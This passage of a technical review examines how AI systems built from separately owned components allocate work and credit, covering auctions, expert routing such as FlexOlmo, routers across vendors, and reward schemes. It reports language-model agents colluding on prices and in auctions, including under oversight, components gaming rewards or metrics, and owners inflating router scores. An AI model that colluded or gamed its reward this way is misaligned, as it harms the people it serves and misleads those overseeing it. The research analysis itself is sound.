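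Chang and colleagues also tested the cloned society on a larger task, undoing a rotation and a shift of a handwritten digit so that a fixed classifier could recognize it. The society averaged 0.933 out of a possible 1. In all these tests, and in their experiment on transfer between two navigation tasks, each component's action after winning was fixed and only its bidding was trained. An owner's update can also change the action, and the learned bids then become outdated, as Q-values do.

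### Zero profit, and owners with costs

An example task has three steps, a reward of 0.8 at the end and a discount factor of 0.9. Every component has an equally good duplicate and bids truthfully.

| Step | Winning bid and price | What the winner receives, discounted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Zero profit is the right result for learning, because it means the bids have become accurate estimates. But it leaves the components' owners with none of the value, which all goes to whoever sells the first state. That would normally be the assembler, which collects 0.648 at the start, the discounted value of a reward of 0.8 two steps later. The winner at step 2 pays 0.72 and receives 0.8, but this undiscounted gain of 0.08 only compensates it for waiting.

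Owners can recover running costs by bidding less. If each action costs 0.05 in computing, the bids become 0.5125, 0.625 and 0.75, and every winner again breaks even after that cost. Owners can't recover the cost of training a component this way. That money is already spent when the auction begins, and an owner that lowered its bid to earn it back would lose to an equally good rival that didn't, so a firm that foresaw this might never build the component.

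An owner without an equal rival earns more, since it keeps the difference between its own value and the next-best bid, but the assembler needs a second supplier for every job. Chang and colleagues could duplicate components for free. The company would have to find two firms that rank offers equally well, and perhaps pay both a fixed fee outside the auction to keep them in business.

The assembly would also have to make sure that duplicate components belong to different owners. An owner with both copies of the component for step 3 could bid 0.8 with one and 0 with the other. The owner would then pay only the highest bid from another owner, or nothing if there were none, so the duplicate would not raise the price.

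### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of language-model agents, each consisting of two prompts, a fixed bid and an account. The model uses the first prompt to decide whether the agent should wake up in the current situation, and follows the second when the agent acts. The highest bidder among the awake agents acts and pays its full bid to the previous winner, or to "the house" if it is the first winner. The last agent to act collects the reward for the outcome.

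The agents also pay rent every so often, and those that run out of money are removed. A language model writes prompts for new agents, either by varying those of a rich agent or by correcting those of a failing one. A new agent's bid is set slightly above the best competing bid in the first auction it wakes up for, which guarantees it one trial, and the bid never changes after that.

The bids still become informative because the market selects among agents. Agents that bid more than their actions are worth lose money and disappear, while those that bid less make a profit and produce offspring, which bid slightly more and win in their place. Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids approach the true value from below, provided that payoffs don't change over time and good newcomers keep arriving. In their experiments, fixed bids worked better than letting the language model choose the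 bids, giving all agents the same bid, or making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland had done. They see this as consistent with Baum's observation that adjustable bids can lead to speculative bubbles. The result is awkward for separate ownership, since firms would presumably insist on setting their own bids.

The headline results are mostly best runs, and the averages are less impressive:

| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best | Comparison |
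|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, self-improving agents with full access to the task |
| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, an evolutionary coding agent |

On MATH, the average run scored 43.9%, eight points below a single agent using the same model. The economy's agents were at a disadvantage because they could write only 64 to 256 tokens per output. The initial population solved just 15.9% of the problems, so the improvement was large. But an assembler who trains one such system should expect a score closer to the average than to the best run's 57.0%, because nobody knows which run is best until the test results are in. In financial research, the mean was higher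 than the single agent's score, but by only one and a half questions out of 20.

The researchers ran *ablations*, switching off or altering one part of the system at a time. The results suggest that most of the improvement came from rewriting the prompts rather than from the auction. In financial research, the mean fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without the auction, to 33.5% without the mutation of successful agents, and to 26.0% without new agents derived from failing ones. On MATH, raising the rent tenfold or changing the size of the reward lowered the mean by two to five points.

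Qi and colleagues also tested whether one powerful agent would take over the market. They added a generalist with access to all four financial research tools to a population of specialists with one tool each. The generalist's line grew briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks and then shrank back to one agent, while two lines of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. They attribute this to the generalist's prompt filling up with broad advice while the specialists' prompts became more exact about a few recurring mistakes. This is a single test, and the generalist used the same underlying model as the specialists. A large firm entering a real market might bring a much better model as well as more tools.

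A component can also lose its work to another component. In the scientific research task, an early success took ten steps, including three by agents that verified the others' work. The agents that carried out the calculations gradually acquired similar checks in their own prompts, and a later success took only three steps: plan, calculate and answer. Verifiers were still available but didn't wake up. The shorter run was efficient, since its answer scored full marks. But idle agents still pay rent, so a firm that sold only verification would eventually go out of business. If the assembler wants an independent check, it may have to pay for it outside the auction.

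### When the money comes from outside

All the agents in *Economy of Minds* run on one frozen model, and one team's software sets their bids, holds their accounts and writes their successors. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a related "deep market", whose agents are also programs drawn from a large collection and cannot bid more than their wealth. The paper explicitly does not model these agents as maximising utility. The market works by removing bad programs, so it needs no assumption about what their owners want.

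Qi and colleagues prove that an agent that persistently bids more than its actions earn will go bankrupt, but the proof assumes that its account can't be refilled. In practice, a firm could add money between auctions and keep an unprofitable component running for years if controlling the decisions brought the firm some other benefit.

Suppose Owner A has retrained its component to pick the 440-euro offer, so the order is worth 160 euros to A. The supplier of the 520-euro paper now pays Owner B a commission of 100 euros for each sale. Winning is then worth 180 euros to B, because it gets 80 from the company plus the commission. B bids 180, pays A's bid of 160 and makes a profit of 20. Both owners have bid what winning is worth to them. The company may be content if it receives the 160 euros, though in a longer task the payment would go to the owner of the previous component. Either way, its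 assistant has started to buy the paper that the supplier wants to sell. The theorem of Chang and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because components in their system have no income apart from the reward and the next winner's payment.

Several components may also belong to one firm or to cooperating firms. Payments between these components cancel out. Qi and colleagues find that bankruptcy therefore reliably removes a cartel only if every group of members that might survive loses money to outsiders. Otherwise the cartel may persist or become a monopoly.

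### Learned bidders that keep prices low

Bidding programs can arrive at low bids without any agreement between their owners. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reports 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, in which two Q-learning programs bid against each other for an item worth 1 to both. A component and its equally good duplicate would be in the same position. In second-price auctions, the bids rose to the competitive level just below 1. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, they settled at an average of 0.24.

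The programs kept no record of past rounds, so they couldn't plan to punish each other. In a first-price auction, a program that tries a higher bid and beats its rival soon learns to win by the smallest possible margin, which repeatedly brings both back to low bids. This doesn't happen in a second-price auction, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect its payment. First-price bidding became competitive when the programs were told after each auction what bid would have been enough to win. An assembler could easily publish that number.

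Low bids would do more damage in an assembly than in an ordinary auction, where they only cost the seller money. The bids at one step determine which actions look worthwhile at earlier steps, so low bids can change what the system does. In the three-step chain, suppose the two owners with components for the last step both bid 0.2 instead of 0.8. Winning step 2 is then worth only 0.18, so a component that can end the task at step 2 for an immediate reward of 0.3 will win that step, and the system earns 0.3 when it could have earned 0.8.

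These results favour the Vickrey rule over the bucket brigade, but other simulations are less clear. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied many conditions at once and found that, for Q-learning bidders with constant values, the choice between first-price and second-price auctions made almost no difference to the seller's revenue. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders were more sophisticated learning programs, while first-price auctions earned more when the bidders were programs that spread a limited budget over many auctions. The number of bidders mattered in every case, and for the learning programs it mattered more than the auction format. Adding a third supplier for each job may therefore help the assembler more than improving the payment rule, though none of these auctions had a chain of later auctions depending on it.

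Experiments with language models also suggest that adding agents can weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a 2026 study of agents that set prices, two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level and three kept them 36% above it, but five kept them only 3% above it. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented stable coordination altogether. Separate ownership could therefore help prevent collusion if firms use different methods. If they all build on the same few language models, there may be less variety than the number of owners suggests.

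*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers run by language models colluded more when they could message each other. GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though both are now old models. Oversight could reduce the collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it even under oversight. Components that cooperate on a task by exchanging free text already have such a channel, and a form with fixed fields would leave less room for collusion.

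The assembler will find it hard to tell from the bids alone whether anything is wrong. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) examined several simulated markets with prices above the competitive level. Some showed signs of tacit collusion, and part of the excess disappeared when the agents were made short-sighted. In another, the agents didn't punish a rival that lowered its price, and the high price probably came from the limits of the electricity network. The researchers couldn't tell these cases apart from price levels alone. They could test for collusion by making their agents short-sighted, but an assembler can't do that to a component another firm owns.

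### Selling parts of a task

An assembler might attract more bidders if each one had less to value. In the auctions described so far, the winner buys the whole state of the task, so every bidder has to estimate what all of it is worth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "wide market", in which the state is divided into goods and agents buy only the ones they can use. Owner C's payment component might buy the payee, the amount and the authorisation without seeing the rejected offers. This would suit owners who don't want to share everything, and several components could work at the same time.

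The market Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose is also much harder to run. Some goods are useful only in combination, so a simple auction for each one isn't enough, and finding prices at which all the goods sell can be computationally intractable. They assume that some method for finding these prices exists. Selling information is a further problem, because bidders need to see it to know its value but have no reason to pay once they have seen it. One solution they mention is for a separate language model to inspect the information and place the bid, after which its context is deleted. They present the design as a proposal without experiments, and say the most pressing need is for precise theoretical results on whether such markets work.

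## Routing among independently trained experts

A learned router scores each component from the input itself, so it does not need value reports or bids. However, a standard mixture-of-experts model cannot be trained jointly if every owner keeps its data to itself. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model designed for this situation. Owners contribute trained experts instead of data, and the assembler can later remove any expert without retraining the rest.

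### How FlexOlmo joins the experts

Every owner starts from the same *public model*, trained on public data. Each layer of this model contains an attention part, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An owner copies the feed-forward networks and adds the copies beside the originals, giving each layer two experts. The owner then trains the copies on its own data, keeping the attention parts and the original networks frozen.

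Owners never see one another's experts, but each owner trains an expert to work alongside the same frozen public model, which serves as a common reference point. Shi and colleagues found that if owners simply continue training the public model on their own data, the resulting experts diverge too much to combine well.

The router has one row for each expert, a list of numbers as long as the list that represents a token inside the model. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives the expert's score for that token. To make the first version of its row, an owner runs sample documents through a ready-made embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers, and averages those lists. The owner then trains the row along with the expert, while the public expert's row stays frozen. The assembler builds the full model by putting the experts side by side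 and stacking their rows.

At that point each owner's row has competed only with the public row, never with another owner's. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative *bias* $b_i$ to each owner's score. Expert $i$ takes precedence over the public expert only if

$$r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x$$

where $x$ is the token and $r_i$ the expert's row. Having to win by a margin keeps the expert closer to its own subject. For each token, the layer then outputs

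$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{Top-}k}\text{softmax}(r(x))_i\,M_i(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the list of scores and $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run.

Suppose Owners A and B from the purchasing example had contributed experts to such a model, A's trained on price lists and B's on shipping records. The model is processing the word "surcharge" in a supplier's offer. FlexOlmo represents each token with 4,096 numbers, but this example uses two, $x=(2,1)$.

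| Expert | Row | Row times token | Bias | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (1, 1) | 3 | none | 3 | 0.22 |
| Owner A | (2, 0.5) | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.61 |
| Owner B | (0.6, 2) | 3.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 0.17 |

If two experts run per token, the output is 0.61 times the output of A's expert plus 0.22 times the output of the public expert. Some mixture-of-experts models rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. Without the bias, B's expert would have scored 3.2 and taken the public expert's place. The next layer repeats the calculation with a new $x$, so the same token may go to B's expert there.

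### FlexOlmo against merged and jointly trained models

Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion parameters and first combined it with three experts, for mathematics, code and educational text. They averaged the scores over eight groups of benchmarks:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Averaged weights | 39.6 |
| Averaged predictions | 43.4 |
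| FlexOlmo without training to coordinate | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo, rows joined without joint training | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained, equal compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained, equal data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

Training beside the anchor matters most. Without it, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3, whereas leaving out the bias lowered the average by only 0.9 points. As an optional last step, each owner uses a classifier to pick public documents that resemble its private ones, and the assembler tunes all the router's rows on these *proxy* documents.

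The jointly trained models needed all the data in one place, so they were not an option for owners who refuse to pool their data. They took about twice as much compute as FlexOlmo to train on the same amount of text, so the one given equal compute trained on only half the data. FlexOlmo beat that model but scored 3.7 points below the one trained on all the data.

The averaged models in the table are examples of *merging*, the usual way to combine separately trained models. The simplest kind averages the models' weights to produce a single network with no allocator. The assembler cannot then remove B's contribution unless it has kept the original copies. Branch-Train-Merge, which averages predictions instead, keeps the models whole, runs them on the same text, and gives more influence to those that predict it well. Both methods improved on the public model, but neither could send a token to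 different experts in different layers, which Shi and colleagues consider the reason for FlexOlmo's lead.

The abstract gives an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but FlexOlmo's average score of 47.8 is 29.5% higher than the public model's 36.9. Averaging the percentage gains of the eight benchmark groups instead gives almost 280%, because the code score rose from 1.0 to 17.3. About two thirds of the improvement in points came from mathematics and code, where the public model could do very little.

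The full version adds experts for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit. Its average over a wider set of tests was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model, a gain of 23.6%. Router tuning contributed 1.1 points of this. It raised the question answering score from 53.2 to 59.8 but lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5. The experts were the same before and after tuning, so an assembler can change what the system is good at without any owner changing its component.

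Shi and colleagues also tried the method on a stronger public model, adding experts for mathematics and code. The resulting FlexOlmo model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, a single model trained from the same starting point with an equivalent amount of compute. But FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much compute to run.

Results were less favourable in an outside test by Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, which ran the published experts on six groups of general benchmarks. The average score was 44.7 with two experts active per token, 45.5 with four and 41.3 with all seven. Shi and colleagues' reported scores for the full model average 52.2 on the same six groups. Part of the gap may be due to differences in testing and to the absence of the educational-text expert, which was not publicly available. More troubling, a system with only the public and mathematics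 experts averaged 47.8, so adding the other five made it worse on these benchmarks, though they include no tests of writing code, news or poetry.

### Withdrawal and leakage

Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert from the full model. Performance dropped on news writing and was largely unaffected on other tasks. This was a fairly easy case, because the public model scores 76.0 on news writing and the full model only 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would have been a harder test, since the public model scores 8.2 on mathematics and the full model 48.5.

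Ai2 (2025), the institute behind FlexOlmo, presents withdrawal as a form of control that owners keep after deployment. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, says that an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time". The owner still depends on the assembler to carry out the removal, because the assembler holds a copy of the weights. Others can also modify experts once they are published. Pirchert and colleagues subtracted the public expert's weights from each of the others and kept only a compressed version of the difference. With no further training and no access to the owners' data, this raised the average from 45.5 to 47.2 and cut the model to less than a third of its size. An owner may not want strangers to rebuild its component, even if the changes improve the model.

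Owners may also worry that others could recover their data from the weights. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and had each model continue the first 32 tokens of each document ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the data, 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that expert included. They chose mathematics as a likely worst case because it was among their smallest datasets and the expert was trained on it for three passes.

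An owner should probably plan for the 1.6% figure, because anyone who holds the expert's weights can run it outside the mixture. The router row may also reveal information about the owner's documents, since it starts as an average of them. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend *differentially private* training, which mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one document.

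### What an owner controls, and competition for tokens

An owner in this design controls its expert, its row and whether to withdraw, but not how often the router chooses its expert. Because the scores are relative, a new expert can take work away from all the others. If a fourth expert joined the example above and scored 3.5 for "surcharge", the weight of A's expert would fall from 0.61 to 0.45 even though A had changed nothing. The new expert would also replace the public expert as the partner of A's expert. A trained its expert alongside the public one and has never seen the new one, so it cannot check how its expert and the new one work together.

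Pirchert and colleagues found that an expert's best standalone score poorly predicts how much it contributes to the mixture, which also depends on how often the router selects it and which tasks it covers. An assembler that paid owners according to their experts' separate test scores could easily reward the wrong owners.

The formula suggests that an owner could win more tokens by editing its row, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. If B multiplies every number in its row by 1.5, the row's product with the token rises from 3.2 to 4.8 and B's score rises from 2.7 to 4.3. B's expert, which previously would not have run, now ranks first with a weight of about 0.5, even though B has not improved it or looked at any new data. As with doubling one's Q-values, the owner faces no penalty for exaggerating.

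Lengthening its row would help B only to a point, because a longer row also makes negative products more negative, so B would lose tokens that point away from its subject. The assembler could rescale all rows to the same length, but B could then turn its row towards everyday text. Router tuning would be a better defence, because the assembler would adjust the rows according to which experts predict the text well. B would still have some influence through its choice of proxy documents.

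An owner also needs a reason to want more tokens routed to its expert. FlexOlmo has no payments, but a firm paid per token would have a reason, as would a firm that wanted the system to favour its products. Shi and colleagues could not observe owners acting on such incentives because the owners in their experiments are simulated. One team trained all the experts with the same recipe and obtained the news and creative-writing data by sorting a single web collection with a classifier. The experiments are good evidence that experts trained on separate datasets can work together.

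### Successors with more cooperation between owners

In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) criticise how FlexOlmo prepares its router. FlexOlmo chooses the public documents most similar to an owner's data, which tends to produce many near-duplicates, and the experts never see these documents during their own training. MetaMoE selects varied as well as relevant public data as a proxy for each owner's data, and the owner adds this proxy data to its private training data. The router also takes context into account by blending each token with the average of all tokens in the passage, so a word like "order" could go to different experts in a legal text and a purchase request. Jiang and colleagues report that MetaMoE consistently outperforms earlier methods on image and language tasks.

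The last step is to train the whole mixture, including the experts, on the proxy documents. This may well help the experts work together, but it also changes each expert from the version its owner delivered, so the owner would have to test it again to know what it does.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions, use tools or refuse harmful requests. The researchers started from a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Training only the feed-forward networks no longer worked. A tool-use expert trained this way scored 20.3 on its own subject, compared with 46.4 when the parts that read and write tokens were also trained. Experts trained by reinforcement learning needed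 changes to the attention layers too. To merge the experts, the method averages all the shared parts that have diverged and trains a new router on a small sample of data from every subject.

The combined model scored 49.1 overall. Retraining a single model on all the post-training data gave 47.8, and repeating an earlier training stage as well gave 50.5. Averaging the weights of complete models that had been through that earlier stage gave only 6.5.

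Replacing one expert had little effect on performance in the other experts' subjects. A better code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points and the chat score by 1.9, and no other category changed by more than half a point. This is encouraging for systems whose experts are updated by their owners at different times, although the experiment also used a new router. Updating the original model would be much more disruptive because every owner would have to retrain its expert.

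The averaging also seems to weaken an owner's ability to withdraw. If the assembler deletes only that owner's expert, some of what the model learned from the owner's data remains in the shared attention parts. To remove it, the assembler would have to keep every owner's copy of those parts and average them again without the departing owner's copy.

### A safety expert in the mixture

Morrison and colleagues also tested how safe the combined model was, using five benchmarks of harmful requests and attempts to talk a model out of refusing them. Higher scores are better in every column:

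| Experts joined so far | Overall | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 31.3 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.9 | 43.4 | 69.5 |
| + code | 42.3 | 38.5 | 72.4 |
| + tool use | 46.5 | 40.6 | 74.9 |
| + safety | 49.1 | 38.7 | 94.0 |

The safety expert scored 94.6 when combined only with the original model, so the full mixture kept almost all of its effect. The score also held when the team upgraded other experts. But if the safety expert's owner withdrew it, the safety score would presumably fall back to about 75. An assembler that lets any owner withdraw at any time therefore needs to have a replacement safety expert ready.

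The chat score fell by ten points while the overall score rose by almost eighteen. If the company had wanted a pleasant conversational assistant, the overall average would have hidden that the system was moving away from that objective.

Owners of experts on other subjects also affect safety. When Morrison and colleagues trained the mathematics expert on mathematical instructions alone, its safety score was 43.2, below the original model's. With general instruction data mixed in, the score was 72.7. An owner that left out the general data to save money might not notice the difference, because its mathematics tests would not measure safety.

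In the main results, all five experts ran on every token, so the router only decided how much weight each received. With one active expert per token, the safety score fell to 86.5 and the overall score to 31.1. One team trained all the experts in good faith, so the tests don't show whether a safety expert could counteract another expert whose owner had deliberately trained it to behave badly.

### Routers that choose among vendors' models

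A router can also choose among complete models from different vendors. It estimates how well each model would answer a question, may subtract a penalty for price, and forwards the question to one of them. The vendors don't have to cooperate or share a starting point, and their weights stay on their own servers. This arrangement is much closer to real separate ownership than FlexOlmo's simulation, but the components do less together because a single model usually writes the whole answer.

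The benefit of routing depends on the models failing on different questions. Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, another answers 65, and at least one of them is right on 85. Always using the better model gives 70 correct answers, while a perfect router, usually called an *oracle*, would give 85. A real router has to predict which model will be right before the models answer.

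*LLMRouterBench* (2026) measured how well routers choose among models, using 33 models, 21 datasets and more than 400,000 test instances. The models complemented one another, but most routing methods performed about equally well under the same test conditions. Several recent methods, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All remained far below an oracle that picks the best model for each query, mainly because they failed to pick the model that could answer even though it was in the pool. Adding many more models brought little improvement.

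Shi and colleagues tested a router of this kind on their own experts and found that its mistakes can greatly reduce the system's score. A language model named the subject of each question, and the matching expert then answered alone. The mathematics expert scored 50.4 on mathematics, but the full system scored 41.5 with one language model as the router and 21.5 with another. The experts were the same in both cases, so the assembler's choice of router alone nearly halved the score.

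A vendor controls its model and price and can withdraw at any time, but it cannot edit the router's estimates, which belong to the assembler. It could still try to attract questions by lowering its price or by training its model on the kinds of questions that assemblers use to fit their routers. A vendor can also replace its model without changing the model's name. The router would then keep sending questions to the new model based on the old model's answers, until the assembler tested the models again.

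## Tuning components for a shared result, and how they leave their roles

A router has to work with the components as their owners trained them, but an assembler can also have them tuned to improve the final result. The purchasing company, for example, could score every order and ask Owners A and B to retrain their components to raise that score. But it is hard to tell from one score which component was responsible for it, and a component may raise the score by doing something other than its own job.

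### One score for many components

The simplest method is to reward every component with the full score. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) explains why this works badly in large systems. Each component has only a small effect on the score, so its learning algorithm can hardly detect that effect among all the others. If A improves its price estimates in a week when several suppliers deliver late, the score falls and A's component wrongly learns that the new estimates are worse.

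Wolpert and Tumer look for rewards that are *factored*, meaning a component can raise them only in ways that also help the system, and *learnable*, meaning they depend mainly on what the component itself does. The full score is factored but hard to learn from.

Private objectives are often easier to learn from but not factored. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, every driver wants to arrive quickly, and the sum of these private objectives is a sensible measure of traffic flow. The drivers still end up in a jam because each ignores the delay they cause others. So components that each pursue their own objective may not serve the overall objective, even when it is exactly the sum of theirs.

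### Difference rewards

A *difference reward* pays a component the system's score minus the score the system would have had without that component's contribution:

$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i},c_i)$$

Here $G$ is the system's score, $z$ is what all the components do, and $z_{-i}$ is what all except component $i$ do. A fixed default $c_i$ replaces component $i$'s output. Wolpert and Tumer call one version the *wonderful life utility*, because it compares the world with one in which the component never existed.

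Suppose the company's usual supplier sells the paper for 560 euros and delivers on time. The score is again the paper's value of 600 euros minus its cost, and late delivery adds 200 euros to the cost.

| Components in use | What the assistant buys | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | From the usual supplier | 40 |
| A only | The 410-euro offer, which arrives late | −10 |
| B only | The 520-euro offer | 80 |
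| A and B | The 440-euro offer | 160 |

A's difference reward is 160 − 80 = 80, and B's is 160 − (−10) = 170. If A improves its component and the assistant finds paper that arrives on time for 420 euros, the system's score rises by 20 to 180. The score without A is still 80, so A's reward also rises by 20, to 100. When only one component changes, its reward always changes by the same amount as the system's score, because the second term of the formula does not depend on that component's output. According to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, this is true whatever default the designer chooses.

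A difference reward can fail when several components change at once. If B's next update makes its forecasts worse, the score might fall to 140 with both components and to 30 without A's. A's reward would then rise from 80 to 110 (140 minus 30), even though the company was worse off. A would also gain if B's component trained alongside A's for months and came to perform badly without it. An owner on a difference reward therefore has some reason to make the other components dependent on its own.

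The two rewards in the example add up to 250, which is more than the order's score of 160. This doesn't matter if they are only training signals, but a company that paid them in euros would lose money. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that when components interact, assigning each component a single number cannot account for the value of every possible group. In the example, A adds 80 to a system that already has B, but lowers the score by 50 when it works alone.

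The *Shapley value* averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could join. That gives A (−50 + 80)/2 = 15 and B (40 + 170)/2 = 105. The total, 120, equals the improvement over the usual supplier, so the company could afford it. But an owner could then gain from an update that made the system worse. If A's update raised the score of A alone from −10 to 90 but lowered the joint score from 160 to 140, A's Shapley value would rise from 15 to 55.

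Measuring a component's contribution is also difficult. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, it requires either rerunning the task without the contribution or using a model to estimate the outcome. Removing a component puts the others in an unfamiliar situation. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), components describe separate regions of an image and another component writes the full report. When the researchers removed one description, the change in score depended partly on how well the report-writing component could make up for the gap. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that removal-based rewards often improved pairs of language models on mathematical problems, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

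Wolpert and Tumer point out that a designer who controls the agents' whole "psychology" doesn't need auctions or other devices to make them honest. An assembler of separately owned components has much less control. It can pay Owner A a difference reward but cannot make A train its component on that reward.

### Rewarding only the component that is chosen

An assembler might instead reward only the component whose output it uses, for example by paying a vendor for each question its model answers correctly. Ben-Gal and Tong show the effect in a system with two components and a router that uses component 1's answer 80% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

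| Correct answers | Average reward to component 1 | Component 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Component 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Component 2 only | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are correct, component 1 earns 0.8 that would otherwise have gone to component 2, but it contributes nothing because component 2 would have been right anyway. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that training on such rewards increases each component's own income, which may not improve the system. A Vickrey auction corrects for this in a single decision. If every component bids truthfully, the winner pays what its best rival would have earned and keeps only the value it added.

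Ben-Gal and Tong also trained teams of nine small language models on school mathematics problems. In 24 of 30 comparisons, models rewarded for their estimated contribution improved more than models that received the full score. At one of the higher learning rates, four of ten models trained on the full score became much worse, but none of those trained on contributions did. The researchers found no clear difference in training with three models per team. This fits Wolpert and Tumer's explanation that the full score is a poor signal mainly in larger systems.

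The nine-model test used a router that chose at random. With a learned router that had become confident in its choices, one way of estimating contributions was about fifteen times as noisy as the full score, because it relied on answers from components that the router now seldom chose. A company that always uses the same vendor will therefore find it hard to estimate what other vendors could contribute.

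### Optimas: a local reward for each component

Running the whole system to test every possible change is expensive. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, reduce the number of runs by training a *local reward function* for each component. This function scores a component's output $y_k$ for an input $x_k$, and its ranking should agree with the system's score $R$:

$$r_k(x_k,y_k^+)\ge r_k(x_k,y_k^-)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[R\mid y_k^+]\ge\mathbb{E}[R\mid y_k^-]$$

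If the local reward ranks one output above another, the system should do at least as well on average after the first output as after the second. To collect training data, Optimas runs the system up to component $k$ and draws two different outputs from that component. It then runs the rest of the system several times from each output and records which one led to the better average score.

In each round, Optimas picks a component at random and tunes it to raise its local reward. The method can rewrite a prompt, train a model's weights or replace one model with another. It keeps the change only if the system's score rises on a small set of test cases. After a change, it updates the local reward functions with fresh data, because earlier components now feed into a component that behaves differently and later ones receive different inputs.

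Wu and colleagues tested five systems, each with its own measure of success:

| Task | Before tuning | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five. DSPy, a widely used tool for optimising prompts, did well on the multi-step questions but lowered the product recommendation score to 18.2. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but on two tasks they did not use the best alternative in their table. Using the best one for every task, and counting the untuned system as an alternative, reduces the average gain to about 10.6%.

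The local rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, but only 65% of the time on the medical questions, so testing each change on the whole system is an important safeguard. A local reward also reflects any quirks in the overall score. On the multi-step questions, that score measured word overlap with a reference answer, so the local reward was higher for short answers, and the tuned prompt limited their length.

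Changing one component at a time can leave the system stuck. Wu and colleagues prove only that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. Suppose A and B both treat "deadline" as the day of dispatch, and the system scores 6. It would score 8 if both treated it as the day of arrival, but 1 if only one switched, so Optimas would reject either switch.

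One team built all five systems, but parts of the method suit separately owned components. An assembler can compare outputs and adjust prompts without seeing any weights. It could also give Owner A the local reward function as a training target, so A wouldn't need to see B's component. If B then updated its component without warning, A would be training towards an outdated target.

### SysDPO: learning from comparisons of whole runs

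People sometimes find it easier to compare two results than to score either one. In *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use such comparisons to train several components together. In their opening example, a user asks for three pictures of a cat becoming angrier. GPT-4 writes three captions and the image generator DALL-E draws each one accurately, but in one run the pictures show no clear progression. Judging the components separately would miss this problem.

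Their method, SysDPO, extends *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a single model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. SysDPO treats a whole run, including what the components pass to one another, as the output. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the components' outputs, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

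$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_i\left[\log\frac{p_i(y_i^w)}{\bar p_i(y_i^w)}-\log\frac{p_i(y_i^l)}{\bar p_i(y_i^l)}\right]\right)$$

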